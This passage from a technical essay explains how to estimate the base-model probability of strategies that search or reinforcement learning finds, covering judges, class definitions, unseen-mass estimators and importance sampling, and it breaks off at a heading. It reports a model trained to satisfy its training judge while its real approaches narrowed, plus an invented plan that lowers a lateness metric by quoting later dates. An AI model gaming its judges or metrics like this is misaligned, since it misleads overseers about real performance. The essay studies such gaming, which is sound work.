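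For a model with three billion parameters, the number fell from 2.30 before reinforcement learning to 1.79 after it. For a seven-billion-parameter model, it fell from 1.96 to 1.76. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge instead, the smaller model's number also fell, but by less, from 2.13 to 1.79, a drop of 0.34 rather than 0.52.

Training methods that reward varied output didn't prevent the decline. One of them rewards solutions for sharing little wording. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, the measured variety of wording rose, but 80.6% of the increase came from solutions that used the same approach but worded it more differently.

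### Training a model to satisfy the judge

Lee and colleagues next rewarded the three-billion-parameter model for approaches that a judge considered distinct. To reduce costs, they used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as the judge during training. It grouped the correct solutions to each problem. In the simplest version of the reward, a solution in a group of $n$ received a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a solution alone in its group received 1 and one in a group of four received 0.5. They kept GPT-5.2 out of training and used it as a check. The table shows the expected number of approaches per 16 correct solutions.

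| Model | Judge used in training | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Trained for correct answers only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Also rewarded for distinct approaches | 1.66 | 1.43 |

The rewarded model lost 18% of its approaches as counted by Qwen, the training judge, which is about as much as the model trained for correct answers only. It lost 38% as counted by GPT-5.2, the separate judge. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen before training but fewer afterwards. The model probably learned to write solutions that Qwen would put in different groups, while its actual strategies narrowed. Two other forms of the bonus gave similar results. The experiment used one small model, so it is unclear how far the effect carries over to larger ones.

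Search can exploit a judge in the same way without any training. Suppose the courier company rejects every plan that a judge recognises as quoting later dates. If 50 of 1,000 candidates use this strategy and the judge misses one in ten, about five remain. If those five have the best scores, search returns one of them, and the same judge would then classify it as using some other strategy. The judge used to measure class probabilities should therefore be one that the search did not use.

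### The same behaviour from different algorithms

Programs, unlike texts, can be run to test whether they behave the same, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Programs that behave the same can still use different algorithms. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) shows two correct solutions to one programming problem. One simulates the process step by step. The other uses binary lifting, which works out in advance where jumps of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would lead. The two solutions need different amounts of time and memory.

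Comparing outputs would put every correct program in the same class. Jangra and Muresan also describe a stricter test from earlier work, which compares programs' intermediate states as they run. This test is precise, but it works only for problems whose intermediate steps can be matched between programs.

The courier's search compares plans only by the predicted number of late parcels, so a plan to hire many drivers and a plan to quote later dates could get the same score. Grouping plans by their actions can be too strict, since "add two days to every quote" and "start the delivery clock a day after the order" are different actions that both lower the count without bringing any parcel sooner. If the concern is that a plan might lower the count without improving delivery, the grouping should depend on how each plan lowers it. A simulation that tracks arrival times as well as late parcels would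 help, because hiring drivers changes arrival times and quoting later dates doesn't.

How finely to divide algorithms is a separate choice. Jangra and Muresan had six models rate the similarity of 100 pairs of programs, and concluded that the models disagreed mainly about how similar two programs must be to count as the same. They also described each program at three levels, using fixed lists of 13 paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures. Automated judges had selected their 7,623 pairs of human-written programs for being different. Of these pairs, 43% differ in paradigm, 69% differ in paradigm or technique, and 91% differ in at least one of the three.

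### How the level of detail changes the probability

The level of detail affects the probability of a single class even more. If every plan in one class also belongs to a broader class, the narrower class can't be more probable than the broader one. Suppose search returns an extreme version of the later-dates plan that adds 60 days to every quote. The table describes this plan at four levels of detail. All the figures are invented, and surprisals are in nats.

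| Description of the plan | Probability | Surprisal | Average surprisal of base model's plans at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the promises | 5% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Quote later dates | 0.5% | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Quote dates so late that nothing can be late | 1 in a million | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| The exact 400-token text | $6 \times 10^{-111}$ | 253.8 | 240 |

All four probabilities are correct for the same plan. Someone who reports only the top row could say that the base model proposes this kind of plan once in every 20 samples, but most of those samples offer text alerts, wider delivery windows or a choice of delivery day. An extreme plan can look common when it is grouped with ordinary ones, because the class probability covers every plan in the class.

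Splitting the probability shows where the plan becomes unusual:

$$10^{-6} = \underbrace{0.05}_{\text{change promises}} \times \underbrace{0.1}_{\text{later dates, given that}} \times \underbrace{0.0002}_{\text{extreme, given that}}$$

Changing the promises accounts for 3.0 of the 13.8 nats, choosing later dates for 2.3, and going to the extreme for 8.5. In this example, quoting later dates is uncommon but unremarkable, while going to the extreme is very rare. Readers shown only the third row would wrongly conclude that the base model hardly ever proposes moving the dates.

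The opposite mistake is to make an ordinary plan look rare by describing it in detail. "Hire drivers" might have a probability of 60%, "hire temporary drivers for December" 3%, and "hire eleven temporary drivers for the northern depot, starting on the third" one in a million. The last probability is the same as the extreme plan's, but it is low only because the description includes many details that could have been different. Someone describing a plan they have already seen can make its probability as small as they like by adding details.

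A fair comparison requires describing every plan at the same level, with the same kinds of detail. If the third level records only how far a plan goes, the hiring plan becomes "hire a moderate number of drivers", which might have a probability of 30%. The table's last column gives the average surprisal of the base model's own plans at each level, which is the entropy over classes at that level. The extreme plan's surprisal is 9.8 nats above this average at the third level. It is 13.8 nats above the average at the level of exact wording, but the surprisals of ordinary plans vary there by about 20 nats in either direction.

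A related check is to ask how often the base model produces anything that rare. For a strategy $c$, let

$$T(c) = \sum_{c' :\, P(c' \mid x) \,\leq\, P(c \mid x)} P(c' \mid x)$$

$T$ is the chance that a fresh sample belongs to a class no more probable than $c$. If the surprisals at the level of exact wording followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 nats, $T$ would be about 25% for the extreme plan, so the plan would not be unusual at that level. If $T$ is one in 10,000 at the third level, the plan is rare even among unusual plans. $T$ is harder to estimate than a single class probability because it depends on every rare class. But it protects against the trick with the eleven drivers, since finer descriptions make the other plans rarer too.

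### Fix the definition before seeing the samples

Researchers can also change the estimate by adjusting the class definition after they see the counts. Suppose none of 2,000 base samples openly quotes later dates, but six recommend "cautious" ones. Including those six in the class gives an estimate of 0.3%, and excluding them gives zero. Either choice is defensible, and someone who already knows the counts will find it hard to ignore the result when choosing.

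The remedy is to write the definition before looking at the base samples. For the courier, the definition might be: "The plan lowers the number of late parcels mainly by quoting dates later than the company expects to deliver." It should also cover foreseeable borderline cases. For example, correcting quoted dates that were too early doesn't count, and a plan that also hires drivers counts if the later dates produce most of the improvement.

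The definition has to describe what the search found, so it can only be written afterward and may include incidental features of that one plan. Someone who has seen only the task can reduce this risk by drawing up the levels in advance, much as Jangra and Muresan use fixed lists for programs. The search's plan then goes through the same classification as all the others.

Definitions rarely work at the first attempt, so researchers can reasonably revise them on trial samples as long as the final estimate uses fresh ones. Lee and colleagues developed their judge's instructions on separate pairs and kept the 80 human-labelled pairs for the final test. Fu and colleagues fixed their threshold before comparing training methods. If the strategy is rare, the trial samples probably won't contain it, so the researchers will have to write examples, along with near misses such as honest but cautious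 dates. Before relying on a model to apply the definition, they can have two people label these examples independently to see how consistently it can be applied.

Reporting results at several levels, as in the table, and from two judges makes it harder to pick the level or judge that gives the most striking number. Neither adds much cost. Lee and colleagues paid about $7 to group up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems, and at that rate a million texts of similar length would cost roughly $730. For much larger samples, cheap embeddings could pick out candidates for the judge, as long as the judge also checks a random selection of the rest for plans the embeddings missed.

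Finally, the judge shouldn't know which plans came from search. If it does, it may look for trickery in those plans and read the same sentence more charitably in a base sample. Fu and colleagues hid from their annotators which training method had produced each solution. For the courier, this means shuffling the search's plans in with the base samples and removing scores, search-round numbers and other traces of the search. Length and formatting can also reveal where a plan came from, so some of the base samples should resemble the search's plans in both.

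## Work out what a finite set of samples can show

Suppose the courier company's analysts have fixed a reference distribution and a definition of the invented later-dates strategy. They draw $n$ plans from the base model, and none of them uses the strategy. The estimated class probability is zero, but the true probability could still be fairly large if $n$ is small.

### When no sample uses the strategy

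As in best-of-n search, $n$ independent samples all miss a strategy of class probability $p$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. If the true probability were above the limit, more than 95% of sets of this many samples would contain the strategy at least once.

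| Samples, none using the strategy | 95% upper limit on its probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

McCabe and colleagues point out that semantic-entropy studies usually draw ten samples. If none of ten sampled plans uses the strategy, the model could still use it in a quarter of its plans. Even 2,000 plans without the strategy can't rule out a probability of one in a thousand, because 13.5% of samples of that size would miss a strategy that common.

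Telling a rare strategy from an extremely rare one is even harder. A set of 2,000 samples would miss a one-in-10,000 strategy 82% of the time and a one-in-a-million strategy 99.8% of the time. If the two probabilities seemed equally likely beforehand, missing the strategy raises the chance that the lower one is right from 50% to only 55%. A strategy's absence from a sample of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence that the base model would almost never produce it.

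A single hit, meaning one sample that uses the strategy, leaves nearly as much uncertainty. One hit in 2,000 samples gives an estimate of 0.05%, with a 95% interval from about 0.0013% to 0.28%.

No formula that uses only the number of hits can lower this limit and still be right at least 95% of the time. Suppose a method reported some limit $L$ below $1-0.05^{1/n}$ whenever none of the $n$ samples was a hit. If the true probability were just above $L$, this would happen more than 5% of the time, and the reported limit would be too low each time.

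Larger samples are feasible up to a point. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which each model made at least 16,384 attempts per problem, then continued until it had 10 successes or 32,768 attempts. If none of 32,768 attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about one in 11,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 90 times as many samples, or roughly three million. At the rate Lee and colleagues paid for judging, classifying that many plans would cost about $2,200, plus the cost of generating 1.2 billion tokens. Both costs would be a thousand times higher for a limit of one in a billion.

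### Why the strategy must be chosen in advance

The limit of $3/n$ applies to a strategy that the analysts choose before looking at the samples, but not to one they choose because it is missing from them. Suppose a model uses 500 strategies with equal probability, 0.2% each. A sample of 2,000 plans will miss about nine of them. Applying the limit to any of those nine would give a probability of at most 0.15%, which is too low.

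Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, gives a medical example. In 2006, New Zealand reported 58 new cancer cases among Maori females under 30, and these cases included only 37 of the 75 types of cancer in the study. The other 38 types could obviously still occur, and a useful limit would have to cover all of them at once. Painsky proved that, with 95% confidence, no unseen class has a probability above

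$$\min_{r \geq 1} \left( \frac{q^{\,r-1}(1-q)^n}{0.05} \right)^{1/r}, \qquad q = \frac{r-1}{r-1+n}$$

This limit doesn't depend on how many classes exist. For 2,000 samples, it is about 0.42%, nearly three times the limit for a single strategy chosen in advance.

The analysts can use the lower limit if they define the strategy from the search's plan and then draw new base samples. If they instead keep narrowing the definition until no base sample fits it, the limit is invalid, because they chose the class for its absence from those samples. If the search returned ten strategies and they want 95% confidence that all ten limits hold, a standard correction replaces $3/n$ with $\ln(10/0.05)/n$, or about $5.3/n$.

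Painsky's limit assumes that each sample belongs to exactly one class, so that the probabilities add up to one. But a plan can belong to two classes, for example by combining extra drivers with later dates. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) proved that for such data, if the number of categories is unlimited, no useful limit covering every unseen category can depend on the sample size alone. Their limit therefore also uses the observed counts. For one strategy chosen in advance, the $3/n$ limit still holds.

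### The total probability of all unseen strategies

The unseen mass, or missing mass, is the total probability of every class that doesn't appear in the sample. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the best-known estimate of it while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If $f_1$ is the number of classes that appear exactly once, the estimate is

$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose 2,000 courier plans fall into 120 strategies, 60 of which appear once. The estimated unseen mass, which is the probability that a new plan uses a strategy outside the sample, is 60/2,000, or 3%. The estimate comes from treating each plan in turn as the new one. If you set a plan aside and look for its strategy among the other 1,999, you will fail to find it for 60 of the 2,000 plans.

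McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that the estimate, averaged over many sets of $n$ samples, is within $1/n$ of the true value. The error from a single small set can still be large, typically between 14 and 24 percentage points in their simulations with ten samples. More samples make the estimate more stable because changing one sample changes it by at most $2/n$ (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

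The 3% covers all the unseen strategies together. It could consist of 30,000 strategies with a probability of one in a million each, or it could include one with a probability of one in a thousand. Colombi and colleagues give this ambiguity as their reason for studying the most probable unseen class instead of the total. The probability of later dates can't exceed the 3%, but that is a much looser limit than the 0.15% that follows from having no hits. Under Painsky's limit, no unseen strategy has a probability above 0.42%, so it takes at least eight of them to make up 3%.

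An estimate of zero doesn't rule out a rare strategy either. If every strategy in the sample appears at least twice, $f_1$ is zero and so is the estimated unseen mass. But 2,000 samples would probably still miss a strategy whose probability is one in 10,000.

The unseen mass is more useful when it doesn't matter which unseen class comes up. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use it to decide how many times to ask a model the same question, stopping when another answer would barely reduce it. If the correct answer may still be missing, they add a single label, "Everything Else", to the list of possible answers. In the courier problem, that label would cover every strategy missing from the sample, including the later-dates strategy.

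The Good–Turing estimate depends entirely on classes with one member, so it is sensitive to grouping errors. If the judge mistakenly gives 20 ordinary hiring plans a class each, the estimate rises from 3% to 4%. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* when they estimate how many useful instructions their search for better prompts has missed, so they match similar instructions by word overlap before counting. They stress that their estimates cover only what their sampling process could still find. Likewise, a strategy that truncation makes impossible contributes nothing to the unseen mass, however common it would be without truncation.

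### Corrections to entropy and class counts

Most methods for dealing with unseen meanings aim at a better estimate of entropy, which small samples tend to make too low. McCabe and colleagues first estimate the semantic alphabet size, meaning the total number of meaning classes. With $k$ classes in the sample, the Good–Turing version of this estimate is

$$\hat K = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

If ten answers fall into four classes, and two of those classes contain only one answer each, the formula gives an estimate of five classes. If all ten answers differ in meaning, the formula divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues use an estimate based on the entailment scores between answers. Otherwise, they take the larger of the two estimates. They use the result to scale down the observed class frequencies before computing the entropy.

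This correction gave the smallest errors of the three estimators compared, for all five models on all four sets of questions. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error from 2.04 to 0.73. The comparison used ten samples and took the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. A hundred samples would miss most classes with probabilities well below 1%, so the comparison doesn't show how well the correction accounts for them.

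McCabe and Huang start from a formula for the average unseen mass in samples of size $n$, which multiplies each class's probability by the chance that all the samples miss it:

$$E[M] = \sum_c p_c (1-p_c)^n$$

The true probabilities are unknown, so their method, SENECA, estimates them from a trial value $m$ for the unseen mass. It scales down the observed frequencies to add up to $1-m$ and divides $m$ equally among an estimated number of unseen classes. It then looks for a value of $m$ that the formula returns unchanged. In simulations with ten samples and more than ten classes, SENECA had the lowest average error of eight entropy estimators for all eight families of distributions. The advantage almost disappeared when McCabe and Huang used the estimates to detect wrong answers from language models. SENECA and four of the other estimators had AUROCs within about 0.0006 of one another.

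Dividing the unseen mass equally is a reasonable way to estimate entropy, but it can't show how probable one strategy is. If $m$ is 20% and the method assumes five unseen classes, it gives each 4%. The later-dates strategy would get 4% whether its true probability was 10% or one in a million.

The method in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* ignores the names of the classes and uses only how many appear once, twice and so on. It fits a distribution of class probabilities that would explain those numbers. This might show that about 40 strategies have probabilities near one in a thousand, but not whether the "later dates" strategy is one of them. In the paper's tests on detecting wrong answers, the method beat two existing estimators in nine of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its AUROC was never more than 0.015 higher than that of the ordinary estimate from class frequencies.

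A Bayesian estimator starts with a belief about the class probabilities and updates it with the counts. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, needed only 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to detect wrong answers equally well. Unlike the other methods, a Bayesian calculation can produce a separate figure for a named class that never appeared, but that figure depends heavily on the starting belief. In the basic version, every class begins with the same weight $\alpha$. With 100 possible strategies, the average belief about one that is missing from $n$ samples is

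$$\frac{\alpha}{100\alpha + n}$$

For 2,000 samples, this is 0.048% if $\alpha$ is 1 and 0.0005% if $\alpha$ is 0.01, so the same data give results that differ by a factor of about 95. None of these methods therefore gives a better limit than $3/n$ for a named strategy without further assumptions about its probability.

### Errors by the judge

Everything so far assumes that the judge classifies every plan correctly. Let the sensitivity $s$ be the share of later-dates plans that the judge recognises, and let the false-positive rate $f$ be the share of other plans that it wrongly counts as later-dates plans. The share of samples that the judge reports as hits is then, on average,

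$$q = ps + (1-p)f$$

Suppose the strategy has a probability of one in a million and the judge has a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, 100,000 samples will contain about 1,000 false hits and 0.1 plans that use the strategy. The result would look the same if the base model never used the strategy.

In principle, one can subtract the false hits by rearranging the formula:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

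In practice, nobody knows $f$ precisely enough. Suppose the judge wrongly counted 10 of 1,000 test plans that don't use the strategy. The 95% interval for $f$ then runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and counts 1% of the base samples as hits, $p$ could be anywhere from zero to about 0.6%. The upper end of that range is four times the upper limit from 2,000 samples with a perfect judge and no hits, even though this sample is 50 times as large. Drawing more base samples won't help much because the remaining uncertainty is about the judge.

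Missed hits matter even when the judge reports none. A sample produces a true hit only if it uses the strategy and the judge recognises it, which has probability $ps$. The upper limit therefore becomes

$$p \leq \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s} \approx \frac{3}{sn}$$

A sensitivity of 50% doubles the limit, and a sensitivity of 10% makes it ten times as high. A judge that never recognised the strategy would report no hits even if every plan used it. False positives don't raise the limit, because they can only add hits.

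The analysts can measure sensitivity by writing later-dates plans and counting how many the judge recognises. If it recognises 20 out of 20, the same calculation as before gives a 95% upper limit of 14% on the share it misses, and so a lower limit of 86% on its sensitivity for plans like those. The base model's own versions could be harder to recognise, for example if they mention the later dates only within a paragraph about customer communication.

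Having a person recheck every reported hit removes most of the false ones with modest effort. In the sample of 100,000, the person would read about 1,000 plans. If they confirm none of them, the upper limit is again $3/(sn)$, where $s$ is now the chance that a later-dates plan passes both checks. If the judge recognises 90% of such plans and the person confirms 95% of those, $s$ is 0.855, and the upper limit falls from 0.6% to about 0.0035% (one in 28,500).

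The recheck works best if it doesn't repeat the judge's mistakes. A model that misclassifies "cautious dates" as later dates will probably do so again in the recheck. Rechecking can remove false hits but can't recover plans the judge missed, so it makes sense to give the judge lenient instructions and accept more false hits. Reading a random sample of the rejected plans is a poor way to find rare misses. If a random sample of 1,000 rejected plans contains no later-dates plan, the upper limit on the share of rejected plans that use the strategy is still 0.3%.

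### What token probabilities add

A class's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of its known wordings, and Ciosek and colleagues build this lower limit into their Bayesian estimator. The limit is useful for short answers, where a few wordings may account for most of the class's probability, but it is close to zero for 400-token plans.

Such sums can put an upper limit on the probability of one meaning only by adding up the probabilities of wordings with other meanings. If the known wordings of the answer "Paris" have a total probability of 0.9, "London" can have at most 0.1. To show in this way that the "later dates" strategy has a probability below one in a million, the analysts would have to find plans using other strategies whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%.

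Openings give a much better lower limit than complete texts. Let $h$ be some chosen opening of the output. Plans that use strategy $c$ either begin with $h$ or don't, so

$$P(c \mid x) = P(h \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, h) + P(\text{not } h \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, \text{not } h) \;\geq\; P(h \mid x)\,P(c \mid x, h)$$

In the invented courier case, suppose $h$ is "Review the delivery dates we quote". Multiplying its token probabilities gives $P(h \mid x) = 10^{-5}$, with no sampling at all. The analysts then have the base model continue from this opening 100 times, and 10 of the continuations use later dates. The estimate of $P(c \mid x, h)$ is 10%, so the class probability is at least about

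$$10^{-5} \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$$

The 10% is itself uncertain. Ten hits in 100 give a 95% lower limit of about 5.5%, which reduces the lower limit on the class probability to about one in 1.8 million. Ordinary sampling would need around a million plans to produce a single hit at that rate, whereas this estimate took only 100 short runs. The judge's errors also matter less here, because with a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one of the ten hits would be false.

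The token probabilities and the continuations must both come from the reference distribution, with the same temperature and truncation. The analysts can add the contributions from several openings as long as no opening is the beginning of another. For example, adding the contributions from "Review" and "Review the delivery dates" would count some plans twice. The analysts can try many openings and keep the promising ones, but they should then estimate $P(c \mid x, h)$ from new continuations, because the best results in a first batch are partly luck.

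Failing to find a productive opening wouldn't prove the strategy is rare, because it might begin in ways nobody tried. With the single opening above and no hits in 2,000 ordinary samples, the probability of later dates could be anywhere from about one in 1.8 million to about one in 670. Lowering the upper end of this range requires either far more samples or methods designed for rare events.

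## Estimate strategies too rare to appear in ordinary samples

Most methods for estimating the probability of a rare event make the event happen more often and then correct the estimate for that change. The calculation with a chosen opening was a simple case, but it gave only a lower limit because it ignored every other opening. The methods below try to cover all the ways of reaching the event. Researchers have tested them mainly on single words, readability scores and harmful replies, so their use on plans is still speculative.

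### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling draws texts from an altered model $q$ that produces the event more often than the base model $p$ does. Each hit then counts in proportion to how probable the text is under $p$ compared with $q$. For a strategy $c$ and samples $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the altered model, the estimate is

$$\hat P(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \in c]$$

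where the last factor is 1 if the plan uses the strategy and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is right on average, because the altered model produces $y$ with probability $q(y)$ and the weight turns that back into $p(y)$. This requires $q$ to give some probability to every text in the class that $p$ can produce, so the altered model shouldn't use truncation that the base model doesn't.

Suppose the invented courier model can reach the later-dates strategy only through one choice, which it makes with probability one in a million. The altered model makes that choice half the time and is otherwise identical. Each sampled plan that uses the strategy has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5$, or $2 \times 10^{-6}$. About 50 of 100 samples will use it, so the estimate is about $50 \times 2 \times 10^{-6} / 100 = 10^{-6}$, with a standard error of 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million plans to be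 as accurate.

Now suppose there is a second route, in which plans begin with keeping customers informed and end up moving every date. The base model writes such plans with probability nine in a million, so the true class probability, counting both routes, is one in 100,000. The altered model doesn't favour the second route. Half its samples take the first route, so it takes the second only half as often as the base model does. The chance that 100 samples include the second route is about 0.045%. Nearly every run will therefore give an estimate of about one in a million, which is ten times too low, with an apparent standard error of 10%.

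About one run in 2,200 will include the second route. That single hit has a weight of 2, which raises the estimate to 2%, or 2,000 times the true value. The average over endless runs is still correct, but that is little help to someone who has done only one. A typical run misses the second route and gives too low an estimate, which is a problem for the courier question because it makes the plan that search found look rarer than it is.

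Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate two causes of error. If $r$ is the share of the altered model's samples that are hits, the variance of the estimate relative to the squared true probability is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)}{P^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term is large when hits are scarce. In the second term, $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of routes differs between the altered model's hits and the base model's. With one route, $r$ is 0.5 and $\chi^2$ is zero, which gives the 10% error. With the neglected second route, $\chi^2$ is about 90,000 and the true standard error is 42 times the probability.

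The samples don't give a reliable estimate of $\chi^2$, because they miss the routes that contribute most to it. A common check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. In the example, all the observed hits have the same weight, so this check would not reveal the problem.

### Why the weights become unstable in long plans

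The weight of a text is a product with one factor per token:

$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} = \prod_{t} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Small differences between the two models therefore build up over the length of a plan. Suppose the logarithm of each token's factor varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats (an invented figure). The logarithm of the whole weight then has a standard deviation of 0.7 nats over 50 tokens and 2 nats over 400. If these logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective sample size is about $e^{-\sigma^2}$ times the number of samples. A thousand hits are then as informative as about 600 equally weighted ones at 50 tokens, but only 18 at 400. At 0.2 nats per token, a 400-token plan needs about nine million hits to reach an effective sample size of one.

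One way to limit this is to alter only the part of the text that matters. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) let the altered model write the first tokens and then switch to the base model, which they call the target model, so every later factor is exactly 1. This should suit plans whose strategy is set early, but it won't help much if the strategy is decided in the last paragraph.

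They also mix the two models' token probabilities. If the base model contributes a share $\alpha$ at every step, no token can multiply a sample's weight by more than $1/\alpha$. This bound is weak for long texts, because with $\alpha = 1/2$ the weight can still reach about a million after 20 tokens.

### Building the altered model

Angell and colleagues build their altered model by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the target model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The vector is the average activation on examples with the behaviour of interest minus the average on examples without it. A larger multiple makes the behaviour more common but moves the altered model further from the original. They choose the multiple, the switching point and the mixing share by drawing samples under many settings, weighting the hits to reflect the target model's probabilities,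 and picking the setting that gives those weighted hits the highest probability.

In tests on 313 requests and five models, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across the paper's benchmarks, weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. About 500 weighted samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

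The comparison provides little evidence about rarer events. An event with probability one in 10,000 appears once on average in the ordinary samples, and a single hit is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling found nothing, yet they report estimates as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$. The experiments don't check any estimate that small, and missing a route could easily make an estimate that low.

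They also found that harmlessly rewording a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate was just under one in a million for the original request and 19% for the most extreme of 25 rewordings. The courier's analysts might find a similar spread, so it would make sense to estimate the strategy's probability under several wordings of the task before calling it rare.

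Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights instead, which allows more complicated changes. They train a copy of the base model for 300 steps. Each step draws 128 texts from the current copy and adjusts it to increase a stand-in score for the event, minus a penalty for diverging from the base model. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven and shrinks when they are even. Yang and colleagues then compute the estimate from new samples drawn from the finished copy.

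The stand-in is necessary because a yes-or-no verdict provides no training signal while every sample is a "no", but it doesn't have to match the event exactly. For the courier, using the average probability of words about delivery dates would also reward honest date estimates, which would waste some samples. Missing plans that say "arrival window" instead of "date" would be much worse, because training might then make those plans rarer.

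The tests covered 319 events on two fairly small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and the rarest had probabilities near $10^{-9}$. Yang and colleagues could verify these probabilities because a model computes the target token's probability at every position, whether or not it picks that token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives the right answer on average, so even samples without the token contribute to the estimate.

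For token events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples after training to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting training, importance sampling was more than 800 times as efficient at all three text lengths. This is strong evidence that it can work far below the probabilities in Angell and colleagues' comparison.

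The advantage was much smaller for events that required three particular words. When the words had to appear in a given order, the gain after counting training compute was 35-fold for the rarest event, which had a probability of about one in 800,000. When the words could appear in any order, the gain was 11-fold for an event with a probability of about one in 270,000. Part of the drop comes from these events being more common, since training takes the same compute however rare the event is. At probabilities of about one in 10,000 or higher, the method used more compute than ordinary sampling. But the any-order events were also harder because the altered model had to cover all six orders, and a strategy can be reached in far more than six ways.

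Adding a hint to the prompt might be the simplest way to create an altered model for the courier. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to construct one, though they didn't test it. The analysts could sample plans after adding "consider how the company measures lateness", then weight each plan by its probability under the original prompt divided by its probability under the prompt with the hint. They could remove the hint after the first 30 tokens to keep the weights stable. Samples drawn with this hint would probably miss plans that get later dates by communicating with customers, so the analysts would need several hints.

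### Correcting the weights as the text grows

Sequential Monte Carlo reweights partial texts during generation instead of waiting for the end. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a version with learned scores, called twists, that predict how likely a partial text is to end in the event. The algorithm keeps $K$ partial texts and repeats these steps for every token:

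1. Extend each partial text by one token from $q$, which can be the base model or a version guided by the twists.
2. Compute a weight for the new token from the two models' probabilities and the change in the twist $\psi$:

$$w_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})} \cdot \frac{\psi_t(y_{\leq t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{<t})}$$

3. Draw $K$ texts with replacement in proportion to their weights, so that promising texts multiply and unpromising ones tend to disappear.

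At the last token, the judge's verdict of 1 or 0 replaces the twist. Multiplying together the average weight at each token gives the estimate. Poor twists make the estimate noisy, but it is still right on average as long as they never rule out a route completely. The ideal twist is the probability that the base model will end up in the event if it continues from the current text. For the courier, it might be 0.001 after a paragraph about customer messages and 0.1 after one about quoted dates. Knowing these values exactly would already solve the problem, so Zhao and colleagues train a model to approximate them.

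They also derive bounds on the true probability. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the expected logarithm of the estimate is at most $\ln P(c)$, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, they repeat the procedure while keeping among the $K$ texts one exact sample from the event, meaning a text drawn at random from the base model's own hits. The expected logarithm of the estimate is then at least $\ln P(c)$.

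These bounds could reveal the missing route in the courier example. With 100 samples and no copying along the way, the lower bound is about one in a million. An exact sample takes the neglected route 90% of the time, and its weight of 2 raises the upper bound to about 0.7%. The true probability, one in 100,000, lies between them. Seeing such a wide gap, the analysts would know not to trust the lower bound.

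The exact sample is hard to get. One can draw plans from the base model until one uses the strategy, but for a one-in-a-million strategy this takes a million plans on average. The plan that search returned can't serve as the exact sample, because search chose it for its score and it may not be typical of the base model's own later-dates plans. Answering the courier question requires the upper bound, which is easiest to get when the strategy is common enough for ordinary sampling to work.

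Testing a rare property of short stories, Zhao and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of thousands of ordinary samples to obtain one exact sample. Plain importance sampling from the base model usually found no samples with the property to use in the lower bound. When learned twists guided the choice of tokens, the upper and lower bounds nearly met with far fewer samples. The model had only 33 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories.

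### Copying promising beginnings

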